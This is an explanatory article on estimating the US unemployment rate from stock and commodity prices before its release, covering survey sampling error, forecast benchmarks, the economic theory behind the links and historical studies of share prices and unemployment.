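# Estimating the official unemployment rate from stock and commodity prices before it is published

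## How the unemployment rate is published and what a nowcast has to predict

The unemployment rate is the share of a country's labour force that has no job and is looking for one. Governments and central banks use it to set policy, and financial markets can move when it changes by a tenth of a percentage point, but it is published some weeks after the period it describes. Share and commodity prices change every trading day, and investors trade on where they think the economy is heading, so economists have tried to use those prices to estimate the official rate before it comes out. Such an estimate is called a nowcast. Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas (2023), in *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting*, define nowcasting as predicting the present, the very near future or the very recent past. Most of the research on prices and unemployment concerns the United States,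 so the way the US government produces its figure matters here.

### From interviews to a printed number

Each month the US Census Bureau contacts about 60,000 eligible households on behalf of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the unemployment rate. Interviewers ask what each person aged 16 or over was doing during the reference week, usually the Sunday-to-Saturday week containing the 12th. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note*, people count as unemployed if they had no work that week, were available for work, and had made specific efforts to find a job in the four weeks ending with the reference week. People on layoff who expect their employer to recall them need not have searched. Claiming unemployment benefit does not affect whether someone is counted. The rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which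 is the employed and the unemployed together. When an unemployed person stops looking for work, they are no longer counted in either number, so the rate falls even though nobody found a job.

Interviews normally begin the day after the reference week and run for about ten days. A household takes part for four months, drops out for eight and returns for four more, which keeps about three-quarters of the sample the same from month to month and makes changes easier to measure. The Bureau then removes regular seasonal patterns, such as the rise in young people entering the labour force every June, which would otherwise look like a change in the economy. Each month it calculates new seasonal factors but applies them only to the latest household figure. It revises earlier months once a year, going back five years.

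The Bureau of Labor Statistics then rounds the rate to one decimal place, which can make small changes look larger. Calculated from the unemployment and labor force levels in the Bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026), the release for October 2026, the rate was 4.14 percent in August, 4.18 in September and 4.14 in October. The Bureau published 4.1, 4.2 and 4.1, so changes of about 0.04 percentage points appeared as a rise and then a fall of 0.1 points.

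The unemployment rate is published at 8:30 a.m. Eastern time, usually on the first Friday of the following month. *The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators* (Brave, Henken and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical lag as three to four weeks after the reference week. For October 2026, the reference week ran from the 11th to the 17th and the rate was released on 6 November, with fourteen stock-market trading days in between. A forecaster therefore has plenty of prices to use, but the later ones reflect news from weeks the survey did not cover.

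Australia's unemployment rate comes out around two weeks after the end of the reference month, according to freerangestats.info's *Forecasting unemployment* (2019), a statistician's blog post. The US figure for October 2026 came out six days after the end of that month, so Australia's lag is the longer of the two on this count. In both countries the wait is short enough that few other economic statistics come out in time to help, which is a large part of the appeal of prices.

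### Sampling error and the error floor

If the Census Bureau had sampled a different 60,000 households, the unemployment rate would have been slightly different. To account for this sampling error, the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the smallest change that would be statistically significant at the 90 percent level. Its *Changes in selected labor force indicators with a statistical significance test* lists this threshold as 0.21 percentage points for a one-month change in October 2026. The actual change before rounding was −0.03 points.

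Few monthly changes in the unemployment rate are statistically significant. Between January 2024 and March 2026 only two were, in February and July 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate*. The threshold for significance is closer to 0.3 percentage points when unemployment is around 6 percent, and it rises as fewer households respond to the survey. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026) compares February 2022 with June 2025, two months with similar unemployment. The response rate fell from 73.7 to 67.4 percent between them, and the threshold rose from 0.18 to 0.21 points. The St. Louis Fed's economists recommend looking for a cumulative move of at least 0.3 points over three months before concluding that the rate has really changed.

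For forecasting it is handier to have the error as a standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. A 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals* explains, so a threshold of 0.21 implies a standard error of about 0.13 points for the monthly change. Ignoring rounding,

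$$\text{published change} = \text{true change} + \text{sampling noise},$$

and the noise term has a typical size of 0.13.

Now suppose a forecaster knew the true change exactly. Share prices, copper prices and every other outside source could at best supply that knowledge, because none of them carries any information about which households the Census Bureau happened to pick. The forecaster would still miss the published figure by about 0.13 points in a typical month. This is the error floor. (Strictly, the floor is a little lower. Somebody who knew the truth in both months could see how far last month's sample had strayed, and because most households stay in the sample, part of that error persists in a predictable way. Depending on how much persists, the floor comes out somewhere between 0.09 and 0.13. Nobody is in that position, so 0.13 is the more useful number.)

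### Three different things to predict

Studies of prices and unemployment do not all try to predict the same quantity, and the choice matters because of the noise.

The true unemployment rate is the one the Bureau would find if it could interview everybody, which nobody ever observes. People score a nowcast against the published rate, which is the true rate plus sampling noise and rounding. Forecasting unemployment several quarters ahead is a different problem, because most of the events that will determine it have not happened yet.

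The published unemployment rate may not reflect the true state of the economy, as November 2026 shows. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that payrolls, which the Bureau measures in a separate survey of employers, shrank by 6,000, when analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000. Yet the unemployment rate fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent, because the labour force contracted by about 178,000. A forecaster who foresaw the weakness and predicted a higher rate would have been wrong about the rate despite having a reasonable view of the economy. Even the contraction may have been noise, since in October the labour force needed to change by 673,000 for the Bureau to call the change significant. Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) quotes the Bureau as saying that the rate "changed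 little".

Sampling noise matters less in forecasts several quarters ahead, because unemployment has time to move by a full point or more and quarterly averages are more precise than single months. Most of the academic evidence on asset prices also concerns these longer horizons. Share prices might well help predict a recession three quarters away without helping to predict whether next Friday's figure will be 4.0% or 4.1%, so a good result at the long horizon does not replace a test on the next release.

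### The yardsticks

The simplest alternative to any nowcast is to forecast that the next rate will equal the last published one. This no-change benchmark is tested below on a year of US rates that Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026) takes from the Bureau's database.

| Month | Official rate (%) | No-change forecast (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2025 | 4.4 | 4.5 | −0.1 |
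| Jan 2026 | 4.3 | 4.4 | −0.1 |
| Feb 2026 | 4.4 | 4.3 | +0.1 |
| Mar 2026 | 4.3 | 4.4 | −0.1 |
| Apr 2026 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| May 2026 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Jun 2026 | 4.2 | 4.3 | −0.1 |
| Jul 2026 | 4.1 | 4.2 | −0.1 |
| Aug 2026 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| Sep 2026 | 4.2 | 4.1 | +0.1 |
| Oct 2026 | 4.1 | 4.2 | −0.1 |
| Nov 2026 | 4.0 | 4.1 | −0.1 |

The benchmark never missed by more than a tenth. Forecasters usually condense a run of errors into the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared misses, or its square root (RMSE), which is back in percentage points:

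$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(u_t - \hat{u}_t)^2, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}},$$

where $u_t$ is the official rate and $\hat{u}_t$ the forecast. Nine misses of 0.1 and three of zero give an MSE of 0.0075 and an RMSE of 0.087.

That RMSE is below the error floor of 0.13, probably mostly by luck. If the true rate had never moved and each month's noise were independent (it isn't quite), an RMSE this low would occur in roughly one year out of sixteen. The floor holds on average over many months, but a forecaster can beat it for a while, which is a reason to distrust any nowcast with only a year's record.

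The table also makes the benchmark look slightly more accurate than it was, because it uses a revised rate for November 2025. The Bureau first published that rate as 4.6 percent (ABA Banking Journal, 2025), and the 4.5 in today's series is a later revision. Economists call a series as it stood on a past date a vintage. A forecaster in early January 2026 could only have carried forward 4.6 and would have missed the December rate by 0.2 points, which raises the year's RMSE to 0.10. Using 4.5 instead is a small case of look-ahead, which means testing a forecast with information that nobody had on the simulated forecast date.

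The no-change benchmark is less accurate at longer horizons. A forecaster who in late 2025 projected the November rate a year forward would have been off by half a point. The benchmark also does badly when the labour market is suddenly disrupted. Brave and colleagues tested it on the months from January 2018 to March 2026 and found an average absolute error of 0.30 points but an RMSE of 1.13. The RMSE is much higher because squaring gives large errors more weight, and in April 2020 the pandemic raised the rate from 4.4 to 14.8 percent. That single error of 10.4 points, spread over the 96 months in the test, alone gives an RMSE of about 1.06. A model can therefore beat the benchmark by a wide margin over such a period by predicting well in one spring, while adding almost nothing in ordinary months.

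Two other benchmarks are harder to beat than the no-change forecast. The first is a univariate model, which predicts unemployment from its own past alone. A simple one might forecast that a third of last month's change will be repeated, so after a rise of 0.3 points it would predict a further rise of 0.1. If share prices improve on the no-change benchmark but not on a univariate model, they may only reflect momentum already visible in the unemployment series. The second is the consensus, the median forecast of professional economists surveyed shortly before the release. The surprise is the released figure minus the consensus. In the same test, which Brave and colleagues ran to judge their own nowcast, the consensus had an average absolute error of 0.23 points and an RMSE of 0.72. The economists in the survey can already see share prices, so a price-based nowcast that beats the consensus uses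 information they overlooked or misjudged.

### Terms used in the tests

Researchers estimate a model's coefficients on one period of past data, the training window, and check its forecasts on other data, the withheld data. For example, they might fit an equation linking share prices to unemployment from 1990 to 2010, then see how well it forecasts 2011 to 2020. A good fit on the training window alone is weak evidence that a model forecasts well, because a model with enough coefficients can fit almost any history. Results on withheld data can also mislead if the test is poorly designed.

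One series Granger-causes another if adding its past values to the other's own past values improves predictions of the other. This does not show that the first series causes the second. For example, if orders fall sharply, share prices may drop within days and layoffs may follow months later. Share prices then Granger-cause unemployment, even though the drop in prices caused no layoffs.

A series is non-stationary if its average level drifts over time. Share prices are the standard example. Two drifting series can look closely related just because both are drifting. In the Australian post at freerangestats.info, a plot of the levels since the early 2000s shows markedly lower unemployment when share prices were higher, but the pattern disappears in the month-to-month changes.

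### The missing month of October 2025

A lapse in federal funding disrupted this schedule in the autumn of 2025 by suspending the household survey from 1 October to 12 November. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*, the September interviews were already complete, but the Bureau could not publish the results until 20 November, more than six weeks late. Nobody ever collected data for October, so the series has a permanent gap for that month. In *Labor Department won't release full October jobs report due to 43-day shutdown*, Wiseman quotes the Bureau's former commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, who explained that firms can hand over old payroll records, but "the household survey cannot be conducted retrospectively".

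In the November survey, interviewers had twice the usual number of first-time households, and the response rate fell to 64.0 percent, the lowest on record. The change in the unemployment rate needed for statistical significance rose to 0.26 percentage points, partly because the comparison now covered two months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics moved the November release from 5 to 16 December (*Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations*), after the Federal Reserve's final meeting of the year (Bloomberg Law, *BLS Cancels October Jobs Report After Missed Data in Shutdown*, 2025).

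Until 20 November the last published rate was August's 4.3 percent, so the no-change benchmark carried forward a reading from mid-August. No one can score a nowcast of the October rate, because no official figure exists. The Bureau calculated its 2025 average from eleven months and produced no estimate for the fourth quarter, so any quarterly model also has a missing value. Brave and colleagues dropped the whole quarter from their test.

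## The argument that market prices give an information advantage

Share and commodity prices remained available every trading day during the suspension of the household survey. The case for treating them as an early reading of unemployment needs all five of these premises:

1. Everyone sees prices at once, and nobody revises them.
2. Prices reflect what investors expect of profits and hiring.
3. Those expectations bear on the month that the survey measures.
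4. Prices add something to last month's rate, jobless claims and the consensus.
5. The user can act on the result.

### Everyone sees prices at once, and nobody revises them

The argument holds for the prices themselves, since the closing value of a share index is public within seconds and, unlike the unemployment rate, is not revised later. The size of the head start depends on the country. Euro-area unemployment figures typically come out a month after the period they describe, according to *Nowcasting the euro area with social media data* (2025), compared with six days for the US figure for October 2026.

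Many studies, however, use something other than the raw price. *Unemployment Equilibria and Input Prices* (Carruth, Hooker and Oswald, 1998) relates unemployment to the real price of oil, calculated by dividing the producer price index for crude oil by the GDP deflator, a price index for everything the economy produces. Government agencies publish both series after a delay and revise the deflator. *The Stock Market and Aggregate Employment* (Chen and Zhang, 2009) uses several market indicators, including the ratio of household consumption to wealth, which requires official consumption figures. A good result with such a series does not carry over to someone who has only today's prices.

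### Prices reflect expected profits and hiring

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price should fall when investors expect lower profits. For the price to carry information about unemployment, it must also be linked to hiring. Economists have proposed several such links.

One runs through the decision to hire. Recruiting costs money up front, for advertising, interviews and training, and the return comes later, as the worker produces more than they cost. A firm hires when the expected value of a worker exceeds the cost of recruiting one. In the simplest case that value is

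$$J = \frac{y - w}{d + s},$$

where $y$ is what the worker produces per month, $w$ is the wage, $s$ is the chance each month that the job ends, and $d$ is the discount rate, the return investors demand for waiting and for bearing risk. The part that pays for risk is the risk premium. When investors become more nervous the premium goes up, $J$ falls, and some vacancies are no longer worth posting. Fewer unemployed people then find work. Share prices fall too, because investors discount company profits at the same higher rate.

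A change in the discount rate can affect share prices far more than hiring. Suppose a worker brings in $500 a month more than they cost, 3 percent of jobs end each month, and the discount rate rises from 4 to 10 percent a year. The value of the worker falls from $15,000 to about $13,000, or 13 percent. A share paying a constant dividend forever would lose 60 percent, because its dividends carry no similar risk of ending.

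The link is stronger if the payoff from hiring a worker comes further in the future, for instance because people become more skilled on the job. *Asset Prices and Unemployment Fluctuations* (Kehoe, Lopez and colleagues, 2023) models hiring as a risky investment with long-lasting returns. In the model, the price of risk rises sharply in recessions, as it does in the data, and vacancies fall enough to reproduce the actual swings in unemployment.

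Martellini, Menzio and Visschers (2021), in *Revisiting the Hypothesis of High Discounts and High Unemployment*, object that the same reasoning applies to ending a job. A worker and a firm who part ways give up wages and profits now in exchange for a better job for the worker later, so a higher discount rate makes them more reluctant to part. In a model fitted to US data, raising the discount rate from 4 to 10 percent lowered the rate at which unemployed people found jobs by 3.5 percent, but it eventually lowered the rate at which employed people lost them by about 6 percent. Unemployment barely moved, since those two changes would take a rate of 5.0 percent to about 4.9. In the same model, a 5 percent fall in productivity lowered job finding by 10 percent, raised job loss by 20 percent and raised unemployment by 30 percent, which would take a rate of 5.0 percent to 6.5.

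In real recessions job finding falls and job loss rises, so the productivity version fits better. Martellini and colleagues do not consider this conclusive evidence against the discount-rate explanation. When they let workers build up skills, a higher discount rate produced the right pattern for the workforce as a whole, but still the wrong one for older workers. A fall in share prices is hard for a forecaster to interpret because investors may expect lower profits, which is bad news for employment, or may have become more averse to risk, which may matter much less.

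Both kinds of movement are common. Fama (1990), in *Stock Returns, Expected Returns, and Real Activity*, found that growth in production explained 43 percent of the variance of annual returns on the New York Stock Exchange, and that proxies for the return investors demand explained 30 percent. Because the two overlap, together they explained about 58 percent, which left about 42 percent unexplained. Fama's figures also concern production, which is only loosely tied to the unemployment rate over short periods.

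Rising share prices can also increase employment by making shareholders richer. They spend more, and the businesses they buy from hire more staff. This effect is hard to isolate in national data, because investors may have bid up shares in anticipation of a boom that was coming anyway. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) therefore compares US counties. When the national market rose, employment later grew faster in counties with more share wealth relative to local pay. The extra jobs were in businesses that serve local customers, and there were none in industries that sell to the rest of the country, as one would expect if local spending was the cause. The paper estimates that households spend about 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. The relationship between share prices and employment is equally useful to a forecaster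 whether or not it is causal, but the county comparison is good evidence that it is at least partly causal.

For oil the link runs through costs. In the model that Carruth and colleagues use, competition drives profits to zero, so the price of a firm's output just covers its costs:

$$\mu = c(w, i, p_o),$$

where $\mu$ is the level of technology, $c$ is the cost of producing a unit with the technology held fixed, $w$ is the real wage, $i$ the real interest rate and $p_o$ the real oil price. If oil becomes dearer, firms lose money and some close, until another cost comes down. Interest rates depend largely on world markets, so it has to be wages. But workers on low pay have little to lose from being fired and may stop making an effort. They will work hard for less only if other jobs are scarce, so wages fall only as unemployment rises.

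In US data from 1954 to 1995, unemployment and the real oil price moved together. But they could easily move in opposite directions in a particular month, because oil prices also rise when the world economy is booming and factories are hiring. Share prices are also ambiguous. According to freerangestats.info, investors who expect unemployment to rise may also expect interest-rate cuts and pay more for shares, and the market's reaction to unemployment news has changed direction over time.

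### Those expectations bear on the month being measured

Share prices depend on profits far into the future. If a company is worth 25 times its annual profit, one month's profit accounts for one three-hundredth of the price. When an index falls by 10 percent, investors have usually changed their expectations for the next few years.

There is plenty of evidence that investors anticipate the economy. *Stock Returns and Real Activity* (1990) repeated Fama's tests on data from 1889 to 1988 and again found that future growth in production explained a large fraction of the variation in returns. This is encouraging for forecasting a recession but a weakness in a nowcast, because prices may mostly reflect what investors expect next year.

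These links also take time to work. In Chen and Zhang's model of hiring, a fall in the discount rate raises share prices immediately, but new recruits start producing only in the next period. If firms also need time to plan their recruitment, employment responds later still. Consistent with this, the market indicators in their US data predict unemployment mainly two to four years ahead, while past economic figures predict it better up to a year ahead.

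The wealth effect is similarly slow. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues report their main employment estimates seven quarters after the change in share prices. They calculate that a 20 percent rise in the market, roughly a typical year's swing, would raise total hours worked by at least 0.7 percent after two years if the central bank did not respond. Even if all of those hours went to unemployed people, a gain spread evenly over the two years would lower the unemployment rate by about 0.03 percentage points a month, well below the sampling noise of about 0.13 points in the monthly change.

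The more slowly unemployment responds to prices, the less it matters that prices are available immediately. If unemployment follows the oil price by a year, last year's oil price should help to estimate this month's unemployment rate. Carruth and colleagues did find a correlation of 0.72 between unemployment and the real oil price four quarters earlier, against 0.64 for the same quarter. But daily prices give no advantage here. To estimate the rate for November 2026, a forecaster would need the oil price from autumn 2025, which has been public for a year, and most of its effect should already be visible in October's unemployment rate.

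The premise is more plausible when a sudden shock affects share prices and jobs at the same time. Share prices fell steeply in late February and March 2020, and by the April reference week millions of Americans had lost their jobs. Anyone using share prices in April would have correctly expected a higher unemployment rate, but with little idea how much higher. By then, new claims for unemployment benefit had already reached record levels.

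### Prices add something to what forecasters already have

Market prices are available before the unemployment rate is published, but they may add nothing to what forecasters already know. By the time of a release, forecasters have last month's rate, several weeks of jobless claims and the consensus forecast. Share prices respond to the claims figures within minutes of publication, so a price may track unemployment closely only because it tracks claims.

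Benefit claims are a hard benchmark for market prices to beat because they count people on unemployment benefit, which is close to what the household survey tries to measure. *Unemployment Dynamics Forecasting with Machine Learning Regression Models* (2025) reports that an upward drift in continuing claims, the weekly number of people still drawing benefit, almost always precedes a rise in the unemployment rate by a month or two. The Australian author at freerangestats.info chose share prices and interest rates because they are among the few series available before the official rate, but concluded that neither helped and had higher hopes for job vacancies and benefit claims.

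The value of daily data also depends on whether last month's rate is out yet. *Nowcasting the euro area with social media data* gives its models the previous month's unemployment rate, even though in practice it comes out a few weeks later, and calls this a conservative test because it reduces the advantage of daily data. In the United States, models would normally have the previous month's rate, because it usually comes out before the next reference week begins.

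What matters, then, is the part of the change in unemployment that forecasters could not predict without the price. Call its standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $r$ be the correlation between that part and the price signal. If both are normally distributed, knowing the signal leaves an uncertainty of

$$\sigma_{\text{after}} = \sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}.$$

This follows from the standard formula for conditional variance, $\mathrm{Var}(X \mid Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) - \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)^2/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. Dividing by $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ gives $1 - r^2$, and taking the square root converts the variance to a standard deviation. Because $r$ is squared, weak signals reduce the error very little. The table assumes that forecasters without the price would typically miss by 0.15 points.

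| Correlation $r$ | $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ | Reduction in typical error | Error after using the price (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.5% | 0.149 |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | 2% | 0.147 |
| 0.3 | 0.954 | 5% | 0.143 |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 13% | 0.130 |

The last row is already at the error floor, so even a signal that revealed the true unemployment rate exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the unpredicted part of the published change. A price with an impressive correlation of 0.4 with the unpredicted part of the true change would therefore have an $r$ of 0.2 with that of the published change, and would improve the forecast by 2 percent.

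An $r$ of 0.2 would be hard to detect, because a researcher would need about eight years of monthly releases for an estimate of that size to differ significantly from zero. The correlation of 0.72 for oil is not comparable, because it relates the level of unemployment to the level of the oil price. Both drift over long periods, and most of the level of unemployment is predictable from the month before.

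The size of $r$ also limits how far a forecaster should move from the consensus. With $r$ at 0.2 and $\sigma$ at 0.15, an unusually strong signal, two standard deviations from its average, justifies a move of 0.06 points, which is smaller than the 0.1-point steps in which the Bureau publishes the rate.

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a live test of how hard it is to improve on the Bloomberg consensus. Four language models from 2025 searched the web and estimated sixteen US economic indicators every hour until each official release, for figures covering November 2025 to March 2026. Each model's score depended on how well its departures from the consensus explained the move in stock-index futures around the release, with zero meaning no better than the consensus. Every model scored close to zero for the labour market, which the researchers attribute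 to noise in the household survey. That may well be part of the reason, but the labour-market group also includes payrolls, which come from a different survey, and five months of figures are too few to detect a small advantage.

In a follow-up in July and August 2026, a forecaster that departed far from the consensus did worse than one that stayed close to it. Measured against the usual size of surprises in each indicator, actual surprises averaged 0.62. A single model with a plain prompt predicted surprises averaging 0.97, got the direction right 38 percent of the time, and did worse than the consensus. A team of agents built on the same model predicted surprises averaging only 0.26, got the direction right 54 percent of the time, and did slightly better than the consensus. The follow-up lasted only two months and these figures cover all sixteen indicators, but they are consistent with the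 formula, which implies that a forecaster with a weak signal should make small adjustments.

### The user can act on the result

Suppose the share index falls by 5 percent in the fortnight before a release, and a trader's model translates this into an unemployment rate 0.1 percentage points above the consensus. Selling shares before the release would earn the trader nothing on average, because the model uses only the fall in the index, so its information is already in the price. To make a profit, the trader needs information from another source, or another market where the price has not yet adjusted, such as one for contracts that pay out according to the unemployment figure.

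A natural reply is that markets are not perfectly efficient. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argues that they cannot be, at least when information is costly. If prices revealed everything that informed traders know, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who looked up the price for free, so nobody would pay. But if nobody did research, prices would contain no information and somebody could profit by starting, so neither situation can last.

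In their model, prices reveal only part of what informed traders know. Traders can learn $\theta$, one part of the return on a risky asset, at a cost $c$, but nobody can know the rest. Some traders pay for $\theta$ and others only watch the price. When $\theta$ is high, the informed traders buy and the price rises. But the price also moves because the supply of the asset varies at random, and traders who only watch the price cannot tell which caused the change. Later economists often attribute this kind of randomness to noise traders, whom Dow and Gorton describe as people who trade for reasons other than information. A pension fund selling shares to pay its pensioners is an example.

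Traders switch between paying and watching until neither group does better. At that point, as long as there are some of each,

$$\frac{\text{SD of the return, knowing } \theta}{\text{SD of the return, knowing only the price}} = e^{-ac},$$

where SD is the standard deviation and $a$ measures how much traders dislike risk. The advantage that research gives depends only on its cost and on $a$. If $ac$ is 0.02, informed traders face about 2 percent less uncertainty than price-watchers. Adding noise does not change this, because bigger profits attract more informed traders until the price is as informative as before.

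An information advantage is therefore possible, but it goes to people who pay for information that others lack. The best objection to using this argument for a price-based nowcast is Grossman and Stiglitz's own remark that when information is very cheap, the market price will reveal most of it. Share and commodity prices cost almost nothing to look up, and a regression of unemployment on them takes an afternoon, so a trader who relies on one is in the same position as traders who only watch prices. Private payroll records or card-spending data would be more likely to give an advantage. An unusually clever way of combining hundreds of prices may itself be costly information, but the advantage would then come from the method and would last only until others copied it.

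Policymakers, firms and forecasters benefit from a better estimate of unemployment even if every trader already has it. A central bank can use it to set interest rates, and a retailer can use it to decide how many temporary staff to hire. For these users, prices only need to contain some information about unemployment, and looking at several prices together may reveal more. Grossman and Stiglitz note that when a second market opens, uninformed traders can learn from two prices and separate the information from the noise more easily.

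People who use an unemployment estimate need it at different times. According to Zhao and colleagues, Bloomberg gathers the forecasts behind its consensus in the final week before each release. A price-based nowcast could therefore be useful three weeks before a release, even if it adds nothing to the consensus on the morning of publication. The Federal Reserve needed an early estimate in December 2025, when it met before the delayed release of the November figures.

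Policymakers who respond to share prices can weaken the link between those prices and the economy. Many US policymakers believe that falling share prices reduce spending and employment, according to an analysis of Federal Reserve transcripts that Chodorow-Reich and colleagues cite. If the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates enough to offset each fall, spending holds up, and national data will show no relationship between share prices and consumption even though the wealth effect is strong. An estimated link between prices and unemployment may therefore fail if the approach to monetary policy changes.

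## Historical relations between asset prices and unemployment

If share and commodity prices carry information about unemployment, they should have moved with it in the past. Economists have looked for such relations by fitting equations to historical data, mostly American. These studies relate prices to unemployment a month to several years later, or describe a long-run relation between the two. None tries to estimate the next unemployment release.

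### Share indices

The usual tool is a test for Granger causality, which for share prices uses an equation of this form:

$$u_t = a + \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i u_{t-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i p_{t-i} + e_t,$$

where $p$ is the share price or return and $k$ is the number of past periods in the equation. Share prices pass the test if the $c$ terms reduce the errors by more than chance would explain.

*Does the stock market really cause unemployment?* (Pan, 2018) tested whether share prices and unemployment helped to predict each other in 30 advanced and 11 developing or emerging countries. In the G7 countries, share prices helped to predict unemployment, but not the reverse. In the other advanced countries, each helped to predict the other. In the developing and emerging countries, unemployment helped to predict share prices, but share prices did not help to predict unemployment, so a forecaster there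 would have gained little from the local share index. Pan tested groups of countries, so a result may not hold for every country in its group.

Pan also found that share prices and unemployment are cointegrated in every group, meaning that each series drifts but some combination of the two keeps returning to a steady level. Farmer (2013), in *The Stock Market Crash Really Did Cause the Great Recession*, reports the same for the S&P 500 and US unemployment, and says the relation stayed stable for seventy years. Economists have since tested this claim on later data.

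A relation that holds over a long sample may not hold throughout it. Sibande and Gupta used monthly British data from 1855 to 2017 and a model in which the link can strengthen or weaken over time. They found a significant effect of share returns on unemployment and none in the opposite direction, although a joint test of both directions was also significant. Fromentin (2023), in *Time-varying Granger causality between the stock market and unemployment*, applied a similar idea to the United States from January 1960 to October 2020. Share prices and unemployment helped to predict each other only sporadically, mainly around crashes. To use this result, a forecaster would have to recognise such an episode while it is happening, and would have no reason to consult the share index in an ordinary month.

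A statistically significant relationship can also be very weak. Fromentin's period contains 730 months, so in a single test on all of them, a correlation as small as about 0.07 between share prices and the unpredicted part of unemployment would be statistically significant. A correlation that weak would reduce the typical forecast error by about 0.3 percent.

Chen and Zhang give a better idea of size, because they report how much of the later change in unemployment each indicator explains. They used quarterly US data from 1952 to 2007 and fitted

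$$u_{t+H} - u_t = a + b\,x_t + e_{t+H},$$

where $H$ runs from 1 to 16 quarters and $x$ is an indicator that investors' returns are known to follow. The one that comes most directly from the share index is the dividend yield, which is the past year's dividends divided by the index. It explained almost none of the change in unemployment at any horizon.

The best indicator was the term spread, the gap between ten-year and three-month interest rates, which explained 8 percent of the variation in the change over one quarter, 27 percent over four quarters and 44 percent over eight. But the term spread comes from the bond market, and Chen and Zhang attribute its success largely to monetary policy. When the Federal Reserve cuts short-term rates, the spread widens, and the economy usually picks up later.

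Chen and Zhang also tried the ratio of household consumption to wealth, which tends to be high after share prices have fallen. It explained none of the variation in unemployment over one year and 17 percent over four. A high ratio predicted rising unemployment over the next quarter but falling unemployment after that. Applying a relation estimated on two-year changes to next month's figure would therefore move the forecast in the wrong direction.

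Five market indicators together explained 19 percent of the variation over the next quarter. Past changes in unemployment, GDP and company profits, along with an annual measure of firms' market value, explained 28 percent. The market indicators did better over two years or more, explaining up to 43 percent. These long-horizon figures rest on little independent evidence, since 56 years contain only fourteen separate four-year periods. They also measure how well the model fits the data used to estimate it.

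### Differences between industries' share returns

A stock index can stay flat while share prices in different industries diverge. If a market has two industries of equal size, and shares in the first gain 10 percent while shares in the second lose 10 percent, the index does not change. But if investors are right that demand has shifted permanently, the second industry will cut jobs and the first will want to hire. Some of the workers who lose their jobs will lack the skills the first industry needs, or live too far away, so unemployment will rise until they adjust.

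Lilien (1982) tried to measure shifts in labor demand between industries by how much employment growth differed between them, and argued that these shifts accounted for up to half of all fluctuations in unemployment. Abraham and Katz (1986) objected that an ordinary recession also raises this measure, because builders cut far more jobs than hospitals even if nobody needs to change industry.

Because share prices reflect expected profits over many years, a slump that investors expect to pass should move an industry's share price much less than a lasting change in its prospects. Fischer Black conjectured in 1987 that unemployment would rise after periods in which industries' share returns differed widely. Loungani, Rush and Tave (1990) and Brainard and Cutler (1993) tested this idea on US data. According to *New Evidence on Cyclical and Structural Sources of Unemployment* (Chen, Kannan and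 colleagues, 2012), these studies found that the dispersion of returns explained a significant part of the movement in unemployment, even after allowing for the state of the whole economy.

Chen and colleagues define dispersion as

$$D_t = \left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\,(R_{it} - R_t)^2\right]^{1/2},$$

where $R_{it}$ is the growth in industry $i$'s share price, $R_t$ is the growth in the S&P 500 and $W_i$ is the industry's share of total employment. In the example with two industries, $D$ is 10 percent. If both had fallen by 10 percent, it would be zero.

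This formula can show dispersion rising even when no industry has had any news of its own. For example, if the market falls by 10 percent, carmakers' shares, which usually move 1.5 times as much as the market, might fall by 15 percent, while food producers' shares, which usually move half as much as the market, might fall by 5 percent. Brainard and Cutler's method removes this effect by estimating how strongly each industry normally responds to the market and keeping only the rest of its return.

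Chen and colleagues re-estimated the relation on data from the first quarter of 1963 to the third quarter of 2011. They call this an out-of-sample test of the earlier studies because it adds the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, but they did not forecast withheld data. They fitted six equations, one each for GDP growth, the growth of the S&P 500, unemployment, inflation, the Federal Reserve's interest rate and dispersion. Each equation used the previous eight quarters of all six variables. An unexpected one-standard-deviation rise in dispersion raised the unemployment rate by slightly more than 0.25 percentage points at the peak, two years later.

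They also found that dispersion accounted for nearly a quarter of the variance of the errors in predicting unemployment five years ahead. Its share was below 5 percent for people unemployed for less than five weeks and about 40 percent for those unemployed for more than 26 weeks, as one would expect if changing industry takes a long time.

Data on long-term unemployment also help to answer the rival explanation that dispersion rises when markets are turbulent and nervous firms stop hiring. Chen and colleagues replaced dispersion with an index of how much share prices fluctuate over time. The index explained close to 30 percent of the variance for the shortest spells of unemployment and less than 10 percent for spells of 15 weeks or more, the reverse of the pattern for dispersion. The two measures therefore seem to capture different things. The exact percentages are less reliable, because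 each equation has 49 coefficients estimated from fewer than 200 quarters of data.

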